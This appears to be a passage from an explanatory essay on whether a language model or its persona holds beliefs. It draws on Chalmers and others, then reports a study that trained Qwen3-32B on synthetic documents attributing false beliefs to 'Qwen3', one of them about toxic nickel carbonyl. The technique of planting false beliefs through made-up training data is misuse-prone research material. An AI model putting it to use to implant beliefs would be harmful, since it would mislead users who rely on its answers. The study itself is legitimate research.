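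None of the models in the test was playing a mistaken character. Researchers could ask a model playing Darwin how likely an experiment was to detect the ether, how much he would bet on it and whether he would pay for the equipment. If *z* was consistently high in these answers and consistently low when the same model answered as an assistant, interpretationists would have evidence for two conflicting sets of beliefs and would have to say who held each.

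### Whether the predictor or the persona would know

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2025) speaks of quasi-beliefs to avoid assuming that models have minds. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe four of the candidates he considers and the problem each one faces:

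| Candidate | What it is | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The abstract function that the trained numbers define | It behaves too differently from one conversation to another |
| Physical instance | A piece of hardware that runs the model | A conversation can move between servers, and one server can run many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation | The conversation may switch to a different model |
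| Thread | The series of virtual instances that continue one conversation | It can be spread over several machines and models |

Chalmers prefers the thread because he wants the thing we talk with to last for the whole conversation, be coherent, and have the quasi-beliefs it appears to have.

Whether we treat the model or the thread as the knower affects who would know that there is no ether. If the model is the knower, it knows the truth and still writes Darwin's error, much as a novelist can write a character who is wrong. But Chalmers doubts that a model's behaviour is consistent enough for us to attribute one set of quasi-beliefs to it. If the thread is the knower, a conversation in which the model plays Darwin throughout has a different knower from one in which it answers as an assistant. The thread that plays Darwin seems to have the quasi-belief that the ether exists, and the truth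 stored in the model's weights wouldn't count as a quasi-belief of that thread.

This works less well if the user asks Darwin to drop the role halfway through. The model's next reply may be that there is no ether, even though the user has given it no new information on the subject. An actor who did this would have known the truth during the whole performance, and it would be natural to say the same of the thread. Its earlier behaviour would then have been a poor guide to what it quasi-believed.

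Beckmann and Butlin think personas should play a larger part in answering the question, and add two candidates. One ties the individual to a persona within a single instance, and the other to a persona of the model more generally. On either view, "Darwin" and the assistant could count as different believers even though the same trained weights produce both. Darwin would be wrong about light and the assistant right, and neither would have to be pretending.

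Someone might object that a persona is fictional and so can't believe or know anything. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* answers that a chat system is virtual, not fictional, because it responds to what a user actually says, which a character in a novel can't do. It draws on Chalmers's argument about online shopping carts, which also run on many machines around the world and are real enough to hold a person's shopping. This is a good reason not to dismiss personas just because they are virtual, but the comparison can't show that a persona believes anything, because a shopping cart doesn't.

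Jonathan Birch rejects all the candidates that last through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the model's fixed weights connect one step to the next, and that these are too little for a lasting mind. If he is right, only what the user and Darwin have said is carried forward from earlier steps in their conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention heads also pass inner information from earlier words to later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a prediction made at the 101st word or word-piece draws on 64,000 such connections, each carrying 128 numbers. The model could therefore carry a representation of the truth forward internally while only Darwin's error appears in the transcript. Showing that this happens would take an experiment that alters the model's activity.

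Smolin and Wilder offer some evidence that a model's beliefs depend partly on the conversation. They had two models write five separate pieces of reasoning about each case and give several probability estimates after each. About half of the variation in these estimates came from which piece of reasoning the model had just written. A model's answers were easier to predict from answers that followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning usually helped too. Conversations with the same model seem to start from common beliefs, which each conversation can then change.

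### Teaching a model that its own persona is wrong

A model plays Darwin only on request. In 2026, researchers asked whether a chat model is also just predicting a character when it answers as itself. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes two possibilities for Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model might predict what an assistant called "Qwen3" would say, including any mistakes Qwen3 would make. Or the model and Qwen3 might be the same, so that anything the model has learnt is also available to Qwen3.

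To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 mistakenly believed a certain claim. One set said that Qwen3 wrongly denied that lipoic acid helps a particular enzyme work. The documents gave no examples of Qwen3 making the mistake in conversation. The researchers mixed them with twice as many ordinary web documents and trained the model on the mixture.

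They then asked sixteen questions four times each, eight about what Qwen3 believed and eight about the claim itself. They repeated this with five openings to the conversation. One told the model in a sentence or two that it was Qwen3, another did so at length, a third asked it to role-play Qwen3, a fourth told it it was Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, and a fifth gave no instructions. Another language model graded the answers.

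With every opening, the trained model attributed the false belief to Qwen3. When asked about lipoic acid itself, it gave the false answer more often if told that it was Qwen3 than if told that it was Claude or told nothing, and most often when it had to role-play Qwen3. Since the documents stated both the truth and the error, the most natural explanation is that the model had learnt the correct answer but sometimes gave the one it predicted for Qwen3.

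But the effect was moderate and had exceptions. When the documents said that Qwen3 believed the Great Wall was visible from space, the model gave the false answer as often when told it was Claude as when told it was Qwen3. When the documents gave Qwen3 a false belief about haemoglobin, the model rarely gave the false answer even when told it was Qwen3. When the researchers put a sample of the documents about lipoic acid into the conversation instead of training the model on them, it described Qwen3's false belief correctly but didn't adopt it under any of the openings.

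The model was also less willing to adopt false beliefs that could hurt someone. In one example, Qwen3 supposedly believed that nickel carbonyl, a poisonous compound, could form only at industrial temperatures, but it can form at room temperature. The researchers take this reluctance as a sign that the model is more than a neutral predictor and has something like values of its own. But a predictor might also doubt that a careful assistant would hold such a dangerous belief. The researchers considered whether the harmful claims were less plausible, but thought this unlikely because similar training had taught models much stranger things.

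A related experiment dealt with facts that Qwen3 shouldn't have known. The researchers taught the model that Qwen3's training data ended in October 2024, and also taught it true facts from 2025, such as that Mark Carney had won the Canadian election. A model that was predicting Qwen3 should have declined to answer questions about these facts. It did so in these percentages of cases:

| Opening | Declined because of the cutoff date |
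|---|---|
| No instructions | 0% |
| Told it was Claude | 2% |
| Told it was Qwen3 | 5% |
| Told it was Qwen3, at length | 6% |
| Asked to role-play Qwen3 | 17% |

Before the model learnt the facts, it declined to answer between 36% and 56% of the time. So it seems to have declined mainly when it lacked the fact itself, not when Qwen3 was supposed to lack it. If it was predicting a character, that character had access to nearly everything the model had learnt.

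The researchers had thought a much stronger effect plausible and regard the result as mostly negative. They conclude that Qwen3-32B behaves somewhat like a predictor but is mostly better described as simply being Qwen3. If so, the model and the persona would usually know the same things, and which of them knows something would matter mainly when someone asks the model to play another role.

They also doubt how much their positive results show. The model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave like the Qwen3 in the documents, and training on made-up documents may make a model more likely to imitate characters. They propose training the model to answer as Qwen3 without opening instructions and then repeating the questions. If the false answers disappeared, it would mean the model had probably been following an instruction in the original experiment.
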